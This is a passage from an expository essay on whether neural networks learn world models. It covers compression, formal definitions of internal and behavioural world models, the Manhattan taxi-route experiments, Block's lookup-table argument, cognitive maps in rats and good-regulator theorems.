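Knowledge of the grammar alone can therefore reduce the code length by at most $35.44 - 20.93 = 14.51$ bits. If the code lengths of the training sentences fall by more than that, the network must have learned something about which sentences it was trained on.

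Early in training, the log-probabilities of training and held-out sentences rose together towards the −14.51 line in all three networks tested. In the smallest network, both then stayed near it. In the largest, the training sentences rose above the line while the held-out ones became much less probable, and by the end nearly every training sentence in the researchers' samples was more probable than nearly every held-out one. The largest network had first learned the grammar, then damaged that knowledge by memorising the training sentences.

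Wang and colleagues present this as a challenge to Morris and colleagues, who found that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Morris and colleagues mainly compared networks trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas Wang and colleagues followed each network through training.

The invented language also makes it unsurprising that the network learned the grammar first. Learning the grammar could save 14.51 bits per sentence. The training data contained half of the 100,000 possible ABCDE combinations, so memorising exactly which half could save only one more bit. General patterns are much less useful for predicting names and dates, so a network trained on those may not learn the patterns first.

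Even here, the shortest description of the data isn't always the grammar alone. Sorting 60 tokens into six categories takes about 140 bits, while a list of the combinations used in training takes about 100,000. But each combination appeared in 20 of the million training sentences, and the list would save about one bit per sentence, or a million bits in total. The shortest two-part description of this training set (coding each sentence separately) therefore includes the list, even though the list makes predictions on new sentences worse. If each combination had appeared only once, the list would have taken twice as many bits as it saved.

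### Compression that discards information

Everything so far concerns lossless compression. JPEG pictures and MP3 recordings are lossy, which means that they permanently discard details people are unlikely to notice. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, describe the training of language models in these terms. The team, from Princeton University and the company Cohere, measured how much information a model's activations $Z$ carry about the preceding text $X$ and about the text $Y$ that follows. An ideal lossy compression keeps only what helps to predict $Y$. In the theory they use, called the information bottleneck, it minimises

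$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets how much prediction matters relative to brevity. This quantity describes a model's activations and can be small even when its parameters fill a large file.

The researchers followed OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers released versions from different stages of training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the activations first gained information about the following text and then lost information about the preceding text, as the theory predicts. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, completed the first phase but then moved slowly away from the ideal.

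Across 47 open models, the ratio $I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z)$ correlated at 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks. Information about the following text, $I(Y;Z)$, had almost no correlation with scores on its own (0.08), so the models that did better were mainly those that kept less irrelevant information. Compression is therefore linked to performance, but the correlation leaves most of the variation in scores unexplained and doesn't show that compression caused the higher scores. Conklin and colleagues also acknowledge earlier findings that the compression phase can depend on which non-linear function a network uses, and that networks can generalise without compressing.

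The compressed information need not amount to a model of the world, either. Most of what the researchers found in the activations concerned the current token and the few before it. In a companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin attributes generalisation to the way compression places similar things close together. A new prompt then lands near points for which the model already has sensible outputs, and he calls the result interpolation. Interpolation alone is not enough to show that a language model has an internal model of the domain.

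In his essay, he also explains why lossy compression can fail on unfamiliar cases. An MP3 encoder discards sounds outside human hearing, so a recording of a dog whistle might end up silent. The driving system that represented pedestrians as red lights similarly saved space by dropping a distinction its original task never required.

### From a short description to the right structure

A general-purpose compressor of the kind used for zip files contains no arithmetic, but it can shorten the addition table by 95%. It replaces each repeated passage with an instruction to copy the earlier one. Every row of the table is the row above it with the first number moved to the end, so after the first row the compressor needs only one copying instruction and one number per row. At about 28 bits a row, the whole table takes roughly 4,000 bits. The repetition is a real regularity, but it depends on the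 order of the table. If the same sums are in a shuffled list, which is how a network usually gets them, the long repeats disappear, even though the addition rule still holds.

The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in, which is Goodman's problem of "green" and "grue" again. Finzi and colleagues state the standard result that switching between general programming languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. The constant hardly matters for very long data, but it could easily exceed the 200 bits allowed for the addition rule. The rule is longer in a language with no symbol for addition, and a single symbol could stand for a whole table in a language designed around that table.

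In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), an AI agent develops a strategy for a machine-learning task, using a validation set to check its progress. A language model then condenses the strategy into a short message, and a fresh agent, which has never seen the validation set, tries to reproduce the result from the message and the training data. If it succeeds, the strategy can't depend on many details of the validation set, because the message is too short to contain them. But such a short message is enough only because the second agent already has extensive knowledge of machine learning, and the same message would be useless to someone who had never trained a model.

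Computing power matters too, because the shortest program may take far too long to run. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours, so a table of 512 bits contains the entire law. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict any future state by applying the law repeatedly. An observer with less might instead learn about the shapes that emerge, such as gliders, small patterns that move diagonally across the grid. Knowledge of gliders is not written in the law and can take up more space than the law itself, but it allows useful predictions with much less computation.

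Finzi and colleagues call the structural information available to such a limited observer epiplexity. Informally, it is the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a fixed computation budget. On this view, a network could learn a lot of real structure without representing the law that generated its data, and a researcher who looked only for the law would miss that structure. They also stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular unfamiliar task, because the structure a network has learned may be irrelevant to it.

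### Forcing a network to compress

If compression produces generalisation, a network that has to compress should generalise better than one that doesn't. Rajpal and Goodman (2026) tested this in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, using the motion of simulated systems. They mixed the three numbers describing each system's state into ten noisy measurements, using a different random rotation each time, and trained a network to predict the next set of measurements. Its core was a reservoir, a group of 500 units with fixed random connections, whose activity reflects recent inputs. In one version, the output layer received the reservoir's activity directly, while in the other the information first passed through a narrow layer, the bottleneck.

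Both versions learned the three training systems, but only the one with a bottleneck generalised to new rotations of them. It also predicted three systems that were not in its training data, with errors close to those on the new rotations. The abstract calls the bottleneck "necessary" for this kind of generalisation, but the discussion leaves open whether a network could do as well without a compressed representation.

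The best width for the bottleneck weakens the case for compression. Although three numbers were enough to describe each system, the errors were smallest with a bottleneck of ten, equal to the number of measurements. The steps into and out of the bottleneck are linear and the network has only ten outputs, so a bottleneck of ten allows every linear function that a direct connection from the reservoir could compute. Its advantage probably comes from how the researchers trained it. They adjusted the bottleneck gradually by back-propagation over many rotations, and fitted the output layer by a form of regression.

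Activity in the network's ten-unit bottleneck varied mainly in three dimensions, which closely matched the true states of the systems, including those left out of training. The network can't have learned the equations of systems it was never trained on. More plausibly, it learned to recover a smooth three-dimensional path from the measurements and continue it for one step, which works for many systems whatever their laws. Rajpal and Goodman also report that the network can't use each prediction as its next input, which a model of the motion would need to do to forecast more than one step ahead.

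## What it means to have a model of the domain

The argument from unseen cases ends with the claim that the compact thing inside a successful system is a model of how its domain works. To check this claim, we first have to decide what would count as such a model. Researchers have proposed two definitions that are precise enough to test. One concerns a network's activations and the other only its outputs, and a system can meet one and fail the other.

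### Three senses of "generative model"

Some of the disagreement about language models is about what words mean. "Generative model" has at least three meanings, and in the loosest it is anything that produces samples. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. Every language model is a generative model in this sense, but so is a program that always gives every token the same probability, and such a program contains no information about any domain.

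In a richer sense, a generative model represents the hidden state behind the data. If the data are lists of chess moves, the state is the position on the board. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, use a strict version of this idea called a belief state. It is a summary $b_t$ of the tokens so far that is as good as the whole history for predicting what comes next:

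$$P(\text{future} \mid b_t) = P(\text{future} \mid X_1, \dots, X_t).$$

A belief state summarises the history, but it can be as large as a lookup table, because a complete copy of the history also satisfies the equation.

In the most demanding sense, a generative model represents the laws that change the state. This is what "world model" usually means in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error: given the current state and an action, the model predicts the next state. *General agents contain world models* (2025) measures the error of such a model as

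$$\epsilon = |\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)|,$$

the gap between the predicted and true probabilities that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. Having the state does not guarantee having the laws. A program could store the current chess position and have no means of working out what a knight's move would do to it.

A model can also capture a domain's laws to different degrees. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT. For the solar system, it runs from a lookup table to a map, an orrery (a mechanical model with moving planets) and finally a simulator. The map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. The orrery also shows where the planets will be tomorrow, but only the simulator can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier.

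*From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) asks what makes something a world model "rather than a sophisticated generator". Language models generate text, and the dispute is over whether they also represent the state of what the text is about and the laws that govern it.

Training on next tokens doesn't settle either question. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to keep a summary of them. Teoh and colleagues prove that a network's final activations are such a summary, or belief state, if they give the right probabilities for the next token and a second function can predict the next activations from the current ones and the next token. The researchers built a training method on this result, and one of their tests of it comes up below.

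### An internal definition

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition of a model of the state. They leave the effects of actions to future work. Their illustration is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner, and the definition has five parts:

1. The world $W$ is the real living room in all its possible conditions.
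2. An observation function $\alpha$ turns the condition of the room into an input. Here it is the camera.
3. The network turns the input into commands for the motors. We cut it at some layer, so that $f_1$ computes the activations at that layer from the input, and $f_2$ computes the output from those activations.
4. A simplified state $M$ keeps only part of the world, such as the robot's place on a floor plan. The function $\varphi$ takes the room to this simplified state.
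5. A function $g$ takes the activations to the same simplified state.

The activations contain a model of the world if, for every condition $w$ of the room,

$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w))).$$

Two ways of locating the robot on the floor plan must give the same point. The first marks the robot's position on the plan directly. The second takes a camera image, runs the network up to the chosen layer and applies $g$ to the activations. Real networks are rarely exact, so it is enough for the two points to be close, and how close depends on the purpose.

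Both $\varphi$ and $g$ must be simple, and researchers have to decide in advance what counts as simple. Otherwise $g$ could be an elaborate program that finds the robot in a camera image, and its success would not be evidence that the network had found the robot. $g$ is usually linear, which makes it a probe, a simple function trained to predict a chosen quantity from activations. Simplicity is harder to define for $\varphi$ when the world is a real room. Li and colleagues suggest functions that a person can understand and describe, but admit that this is vague.

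Their main real example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Here the world is the reviewers and their feelings, the observation function is the process of writing reviews, and the simplified state is the sentiment. The function $g$ is simple, since it just takes the value of that neuron.

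### Excluding trivial models

The basic equation is easy to satisfy in uninteresting ways, so the definition adds conditions. A model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute the simplified state directly from the input. For example, counts of how often words appear near each other already contain rough linear information about gender and about which capital belongs to which country. If a language model's activations contain the same information, the network may just have passed it on from the input.

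A theorem by Floris Takens shows that a short series of measurements can contain enough information to recover a system's full state. Suppose that $n$ numbers describe the state, that the state changes by a fixed smooth rule, and that an observer records only one number at each step. Under mild conditions, $2n + 1$ successive readings are enough to reconstruct the state. A pendulum's state consists of two numbers, its angle and its speed, so five readings of the angle are enough. The activations of a network trained to predict the next reading might contain the pendulum's full state, including the speed, which nobody recorded. Finding the state there would not show that the network had discovered it, because any five consecutive inputs already contain the same information.

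The theorem guarantees a smooth copy of the state, but this copy may be curved, so not every such model is trivial. If a linear function could recover the true angle and speed from the activations, but no linear function could recover them from the readings, the model would still count as learned.

Here, a model is *emergent* if no equally simple function gets the simplified state from the network's output, whether or not the model appeared suddenly during training. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative must represent sentiment somewhere to do its task. Finding sentiment in a network trained only to predict characters is more interesting.

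Li and colleagues use tic-tac-toe to explain why they think a program needs more than correct answers to count as having a model of its domain. A program could predict every board perfectly from a table with one row for each possible sequence of moves, but they think it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. The table would need 549,946 rows, counting the empty sequence, although the game has only 5,478 possible boards.

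The basic equation alone does not exclude this table. Suppose we build the table as a network in which each sequence activates its own unit. A linear function can map every unit to the right board because it has separate weights for each, so the equation holds. However, the model is not emergent, because the program outputs the board. It is also not learned if the input records who took which square on each turn, because adding up those entries gives the board.

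These two conditions work partly because tic-tac-toe is so simple. In Othello, a move can flip discs that are already on the board, so adding up the moves doesn't give the position. If an Othello table also outputs only the legal moves, its output doesn't contain the board. For doubtful cases, Li and colleagues also suggest replacing $f_1$ with a random function and checking whether a simple $g$ still works. If the random function also gives every sequence its own unit, in any order, a linear function will work just as well, so the linear function's success with the original table is no evidence that the table had computed anything about the board. Testing the linear function on sequences that weren't used to fit it would also reveal the problem, because it would have no useful weights for their units.

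A model that passes all these checks may still be idle. Part of the activations might represent the state while the later layers use only the rest. A *causal* model has to make a difference to some aspect of the output. If $h$ picks out that aspect, there must be a function $\varphi_2$ such that, for activations $z$,

$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z)).$$

For the review network, the aspect was the sentiment of the text it generated. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers fixed the neuron at 0 and positive ones when they fixed it at 1. Changing the activations matters because the equation can hold by coincidence on ordinary inputs. For example, a perfect table of legal moves satisfies the equation for every real game, since the legal moves depend only on the position.

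If the simplified state determines the entire output, so that $f_2(z) = \varphi_2(g(z))$, the model is *causally complete*. The sentiment neuron is not causally complete because it doesn't determine the next character on its own. Li and colleagues suggest that small networks trained on modular addition might qualify, but think it unlikely that anyone will find a complete model inside ChatGPT.

A *local* model meets the conditions for only part of the world. In 2021, Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas gave a language model English descriptions of actions in a restricted setting and found that its activations tracked the resulting situation. There was no evidence that this representation explained anything when the text was about something else. Li and colleagues guess that, in general-purpose systems, local models are the most anyone can hope to find.

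### A behavioural definition

Vafa and colleagues ignore the activations. They assume that the domain is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of tokens and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and token. An illegal token leads to a rejecting state with no way out. Board games and driving around a street network both fit this description.

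A system recovers the automaton if, after every history that leads to a state $q$, it allows exactly the continuations that are legal from $q$. A system allows a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above some threshold, which was 1% in the main tests. It must therefore allow the same set of continuations after any two histories that reach the same state. If the automaton has no redundant states, the system must also allow different sets after histories that reach different states, because any two states of such an automaton differ in at least one legal continuation, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

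The definition is about whole continuations, but Vafa and colleagues prove that a model meets it if it identifies exactly the legal next tokens after every history, since a continuation is legal when each step is. The definition does not require a model to capture why a move is legal. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) points out that a system could respect all the rules in this sense without recovering the causal mechanism behind them.

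A program can get the next token *nearly* always right without a model of the domain. In a variant of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven has no information about the board. But if each column has room for 1,000 discs, then in more than 99% of the possible states no column is full and every move is legal. The program's lack of information shows only in longer continuations, which eventually fill a column and make moves there illegal.

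A version small enough to work through by hand has two columns, left (L) and right (R), with room for two discs each. A state is a pair of disc counts, so there are nine states, which players can reach by 19 histories, including the empty one. The histories LR and RL both lead to the state (1,1), where the legal continuations are L, R, LR and RL. The history LL leads to (2,0), where only R and RR are legal.

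To separate (1,1) from (2,0), we need continuations that are legal from the first state and illegal from the second. There are three, L, LR and RL, but LR is redundant because its first move already shows the difference. The set without redundant members is {L, RL}, and Vafa and colleagues call it the boundary. Write $D$ for all the continuations that are legal from one state and not from the other, and $B$ for the boundary. Write $D_m$ and $B_m$ for the corresponding sets according to the system, after a history leading to each state. Two scores compare them:

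$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D_m|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D|}{|B_m|}.$$

The distinction metric takes pairs of different states and reports recall, the share of the real differences that the system reproduces, and precision, the share of the system's differences that are real. The compression metric takes two histories that reach the same state. There are no real differences in that case, so a pair scores 1 if the system treats the two histories alike and 0 if it doesn't.

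Suppose a program is right about everything except that it gives R no probability after LR. Every move it allows is legal, so it gets a perfect score on a test of next moves. But it allows R after RL and not after LR, although both lead to (1,1), so this pair scores 0 for compression. The true boundary between LR and LL has two members, L and RL. After LR, the program allows L but not RL, so its recall is one half. Its own boundary contains only L, which is also in the true boundary, so its precision is 1.

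A program that always allows both columns makes the opposite mistake of treating all histories alike, so it has perfect compression but a distinction recall of 0.

### Taxis in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the metrics to the Manhattan directions that Quanta's article described. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides from 2014 and represented the borough as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example listed a start, a destination, a series of compass directions and an end token. A state is a pair of intersections, the current one and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

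The researchers made three training sets from this map: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that were shortest after random delays were added to the streets, and 91 million random walks. They trained transformers from scratch on each set and analysed the best model for each, which had 89 million parameters for the shortest routes and 1.5 billion for the other two sets.

All three networks did very well on the usual tests. The turn they rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection from the activations in 91 to 99% of cases. For unseen pairs of start and destination, the network trained on shortest routes produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time. The networks did worse on the new metrics. In the table, a detour means that the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still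 left a way to reach the destination.

| Training rides | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid rides, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with delays | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

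The researchers changed 1% of the turns, whereas Quanta's article described blocking 1% of the streets. The collapse also occurred only in the networks trained on short routes, whose training data rarely included a driver going the wrong way. The network trained on random walks performed almost as well as before until most of its turns were replaced. With 75% of turns replaced by the legal turn it rated least likely, it still completed 51% of its rides.

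To picture what the networks had learned, the researchers drew maps from 6,400 generated rides. They used real streets wherever possible and added a false street only when a ride made an illegal turn, choosing the street that best fit the turns that followed. Even the random-walk network's map included streets labelled north-west that ran east and streets that would have to pass above others. A map drawn from correct rides with random errors inserted at the same rate was much closer to the real one. Scattered random errors therefore don't explain the result, though the network could still have a good map and make systematic mistakes about where the taxi is.

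The compression score of 0.50 also needs careful interpretation, because a single low-probability token was enough to fail a pair of histories. For each pair, the researchers sampled 30 complete continuations after one history and checked every token after the other. The pair failed if the network gave any token a probability below the threshold. If the continuations averaged 60 moves, that would be 1,800 checks per pair, and a network that failed one check in 2,000, independently, would pass only about four pairs in ten. In a smaller run, the random-walk network scored 0.46 with the usual threshold of 1% and 0.79 with a threshold of 0.01%, while both distinction scores stayed at 0.97 or higher. As Vafa and colleagues say, none of the networks was perfect at any threshold, but how far this one fell short depends heavily on which threshold is used.

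Performance on these tests also depends on the amount of training. Teoh and colleagues trained on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one, and ordinary next-token training scored 0.65 for compression. When detours replaced 75% of turns, 85% of rides were valid. Their own method, which also trains the network to predict its next activations, scored 0.71 and 95%. A third method scored only 0.32 for compression, but 87% of its rides with detours were valid, slightly more than with ordinary training. A network can therefore cope with detours without compressing well, at least as these tests measure the two abilities.

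Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps in Othello networks trained on championship games and in general language models. They gave the language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about whether a further statement was consistent with them, and its compression score was 0.21. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the researchers tested it by asking questions, without access to its token probabilities.

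### Where the definitions disagree

A perfect lookup table meets the behavioural definition. For the game with two columns, it needs 19 rows, each listing the legal moves after one history. It always gives the right moves, so by the theorem of Vafa and colleagues it recovers the automaton, and it scores perfectly on compression and distinction. Yet the histories LR and RL have separate rows that happen to have the same contents, and nothing in the table represents the fact that both leave one disc in each column. The table therefore fails the internal definition once the checks for trivial models are added.

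*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) avoids this result by applying compression and distinction to neurons. For two prompts that lead to different states, the distinction score is 1 minus the share of active neurons that the prompts have in common. A table with one unit per history would do well on distinction but badly on compression, because no two histories activate the same unit. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) instead uses both linear probes and output probabilities on the same networks, treating them as complementary.

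For larger domains, the perfect table is only a thought experiment. A typical Manhattan intersection offers about two legal turns, so 97 turns allow around $10^{29}$ routes from a single starting point. No network with 1.5 billion parameters could store them one by one. If such a network met the behavioural definition, it would have to use a more compact method than a table, but the definition doesn't specify which.

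The taxi network trained on random walks shows the opposite disagreement. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its activations and found an accurate map. They averaged the activations for each intersection and identified the taxi's position by finding the closest average. At the best layer, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. The position also affected what the network did. With the taxi one move from its destination, the researchers replaced the activations with those for a different intersection, also one move away. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network usually chose the turn that would have been right from the substituted position.

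They also looked for the streets, which are the laws of this domain. They inserted the representation of an intersection, gave the network a legal turn and measured which of 4,516 intersections' representations grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the streets tested. So the network represents most of the laws, although less reliably than it represents the state.

This map does well on Li and colleagues' conditions. An untrained transformer can serve as their random control, and Vafa's probe found the right intersection in only 10% of cases there, compared with 99% in the trained network, which suggests that the map is learned. It is probably emergent too, because the intersections share only 104 different sets of legal moves, so a list of legal moves can seldom identify an intersection. Changing the represented position changes the next move, so the map is causal.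 It isn't causally complete, since the network also represents the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the representation of direction, more than 99% of moves stayed legal, but arrivals at the most distant destinations fell from 94% to 23%.

The network produced an impossible map because its representations of thousands of intersections overlap in a small part of the activations. On ordinary rides, the signal for the taxi's true position is strong enough to stand out. It weakens on rides that have already lasted 60 moves or more and are still at least 20 moves from the destination. The representation of a different intersection may then become the strongest, and the network can choose a turn that is legal there but illegal at the taxi's true position. Such situations made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of rides like those used to draw the map, but they accounted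 for 57% of the illegal turns on the rides like those used for the map. This makes the model somewhat local, in Li and colleagues' terms.

Beckmann and colleagues explain the compression score in the same way. They examined 146 pairs of histories and could identify the correct shared intersection after both histories in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed. The failures came later, in the continuations. When they kept the histories fixed and only moved the destination further away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether a network has recognised two histories as the same state when they meet. The failures still count under the behavioural definition, however, because it covers the whole continuation.

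The explanation is also incomplete. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the true position after every move, compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with detours from 63% to 72%. A hidden map also doesn't explain the failures of the other two taxi networks. They meet neither definition, since the same method reliably identified only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained on routes with delays.

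## Does correct generalisation require an internal model?

A perfect lookup table gives the right answer in every case without containing a model, so correct answers don't logically guarantee one. The argument from unseen cases is more practical and concerns real systems too small to be such a table. Philosophers and psychologists debated versions of its steps decades before the first large language models.

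Line 1 of the argument is that the system never saw the cases it gets right. This is hard to check for a commercial chatbot but easy for a network trained on addition tables or generated taxi rides, because the researchers made the data themselves. For these networks, we can accept line 1 and examine the rest of the argument.

### The machine that stores every conversation

The classic objection to line 2, the claim that stored cases cannot explain success, comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and it continues this way for the hour. The machine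 would sound sensible throughout, but because it only looks up replies, Block wrote that it has the intelligence of a toaster. Freeborn notes that some sceptics still call language models "blockheads".

The usual reply is that the table would be too large. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10{,}000^{20}$, or $10^{80}$, strings of 20 words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but if only ten words made sense at each point, there would still be $10^{20}$ sensible strings. At one byte each, they would take up about three billion times as much space as a 32-gigabyte language model, and 20 words is only a sentence or two of the conversation.

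Block knew that nobody could build his machine. His argument against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible answers only required the machine to be possible in principle. The number of entries the table would need doesn't undermine his objection to that definition, but it rules out a full table as an explanation of how an actual language model works.

The count does not support line 2 in small domains such as tic-tac-toe or addition modulo 113, because a network of modest size could store the full table. In these domains, the only support for line 2 is that the researcher kept some of the cases out of training.

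### Small tables that cover many cases

Counting rules out a table with one row per case, but not a small table whose rows each cover many cases. Suppose a program looks only at the last two words of a text and stores one next word for each possible pair. Its table needs $10^8$ entries of about 13.3 bits, or roughly 170 megabytes, and gives an answer for every one of the $10^{80}$ strings. Most of these answers would be poor, but the example shows that a program needs little storage to give some answer to an unseen string, so only correct answers need explaining.

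Even a huge number of right answers may have a simple explanation. Column addition uses a table of 200 entries: ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry. With a procedure that works from right to left and passes on the carry, this table adds any two numbers. Without the carry, the table has only 100 entries and the procedure is wrong, but it still gives the right sum whenever no column adds up to ten or more. For numbers of up to 20 digits, only about six pairs in a million meet this condition, but there are $10^{40}$ pairs, so the procedure gets more than $10^{34}$ sums right. Testing pairs picked at random would reveal the error at once, but testing only numbers made of digits from 0 to 4 never would.

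Line 2 therefore rules out only stored *whole* cases as an explanation for success in a large domain. Stored pieces of cases might still explain it, and some networks do seem to work by combining many narrow rules.

Line 3, that the system holds something more compact than its data, is easier to defend, but only because it is a weak claim. Freeborn borrows a standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which a pattern in the data is real if some description of it is shorter than a full list and predicts materially better than chance. The program that averages neighbouring entries in the addition table meets this standard without having the rule. Freeborn accepts such consequences because he holds that understanding comes in degrees. But anyone who uses this standard to defend line 3 needs a further argument to reach line 4.

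### Shortcuts in rats

Line 4, that the compact thing is a model of the domain, has a precedent in animal psychology. In 1946 Edward Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered eighteen new paths in different directions. More than a third of the rats chose a path that led almost straight to where the food had been, compared with about one in eighteen expected by chance. In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Tolman concluded that rats learn something like a map of their surroundings, not just a chain of turns.

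Nobody had rewarded the rats for taking the new path, and a stored sequence of turns could not have produced it. The inference to a map looks natural. But in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps?* (1996), the biologist Andrew Bennett argued that studies of this kind had failed to exclude three simpler explanations:

- The "new" route may not be new, because the animal has travelled it before.
- The animal may recognise a familiar landmark from a new angle and head for it. Tolman's rats had a lamp near the food.
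- The animal may keep a running total of its own turns and distances, which biologists call path integration.

Desert ants rely heavily on the last of these. After wandering in search of food, an ant runs straight back to its nest. If an experimenter carries it some metres to one side, it still runs the same distance in the same direction, and misses the nest by as far as it was moved. An animal with a map of the area could have corrected its course. Bennett thought that the term "cognitive map" had become so unhelpful that biologists should stop using it.

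A defender of Tolman can reply that a running total is an internal record of position. If a simple function could compute the ant's position from its neural activity, that record might satisfy Li and colleagues' definition of a model of the state. But the record would not include where other places are relative to each other. So the disagreement in this case is partly about how much a model has to include.

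A decisive shortcut test would have to rule out all three explanations at once. The experimenter needs a complete record of the animal's earlier movements, and the animal must not be able to see or smell anything near the goal from the start. It must also arrive at the start in a way that disrupts its running total of its movements, perhaps in a closed box that turns on the way. It then has to recognise where it is from its immediate surroundings and work out the direction of the goal. The test needs several starts and goals, because a single success could mean only that the animal had learned one direction from one place.

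Researchers who work with networks can meet some of these conditions more easily. The team that trained the taxi networks had a record of every training route, so it could choose pairs of start and destination that did not appear in training. But a program that only added up its moves north and east, and then turned towards the destination, would also complete many journeys on a regular grid. To detect such a program, the test must include journeys where heading straight for the destination leads to a missing street or the wrong way down a one-way street.

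In the 1970s the neuroscientist John O'Keefe and his colleagues described cells in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. These cells are direct evidence that the rat's brain represents its position, which maze results could only suggest. However, the recordings did not by themselves prove that rats use these cells to find shortcuts.

### Good regulators

These examples show how line 4 can fail, but several theorems are meant to show that it must hold under stated conditions. Their value depends on the definition of a model used in each.

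The oldest argument comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. Conant and Ashby claim in their abstract that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must have the same structure as the system it regulates, and that making a model is therefore necessary.

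The proof supports much less than this. Suppose the weather can be cold, mild or hot, and a device can heat a room, cool it or do nothing. If two actions work equally well in some weather, choosing between them at random would make the device needlessly complicated, so the simplest of the best devices has one fixed action for each kind of weather. Conant and Ashby count this pairing of states with actions as a model. But if the room were so well insulated that it stayed comfortable in any weather, the simplest good regulator would always do nothing, and under the theorem, that would also count as a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that he had perhaps never seen a mathematics paper with a more misleading title and summary than Conant and Ashby's.

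Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem doesn't even cover every good regulator, because it leaves out unnecessarily complicated ones. Their replacement covers them all, in a setting where time moves in steps and nothing is random, but it changes the meaning of "model". For example, suppose a thermostat should keep a room between 19 and 25°C. An observer can list the combinations of thermostat state and room state from which the temperature will always stay in range. For each thermostat state, the observer can treat the room states listed with it as the thermostat's "belief" about the room. When a new reading changes the thermostat's state, the belief changes in a consistent way.

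Virgo and colleagues prove that such an interpretation is available for every good regulator, but they note that the observer imposes it from outside and that it may be trivial. A device with only one internal state, for example, is interpreted as always believing that the room is in one of its safe states. This is how they account for the many simple robots that seem to do their jobs without a model. The theorem therefore concerns what an observer may attribute to a system, although the regularities that make the attribution possible are real.

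Wentworth's post shows that a regulator has to construct an internal model when information about the system must pass through a bottleneck, so that the regulator can't keep everything. The result applies to regulators that are both optimal and minimal. Trained networks are rarely either, and most have far more capacity than such a bottleneck would allow.

### Agents that cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, start from a much more demanding kind of success. Their agent must keep making good decisions after any of a large set of changes to its environment. It receives information about what has changed but no further training. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment with uncertain effects on their diseases.

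The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose that treating a sick patient scores 4 points, treating a healthy one loses 1 point, and doing nothing scores 0. If the doctor can't tell who is sick, treating everyone scores better than treating no one when more than 20% of the patients are sick. We want to find out how common the disease is among ordinary patients, but we can only observe the doctor's decisions. So we mix ordinary patients with patients whom some intervention has cured, and tell the doctor the proportions. Suppose a perfect doctor stops treating when ordinary patients make up less than half of the mixture. At that point 20% of the mixture is sick, so 40% of ordinary patients are sick.

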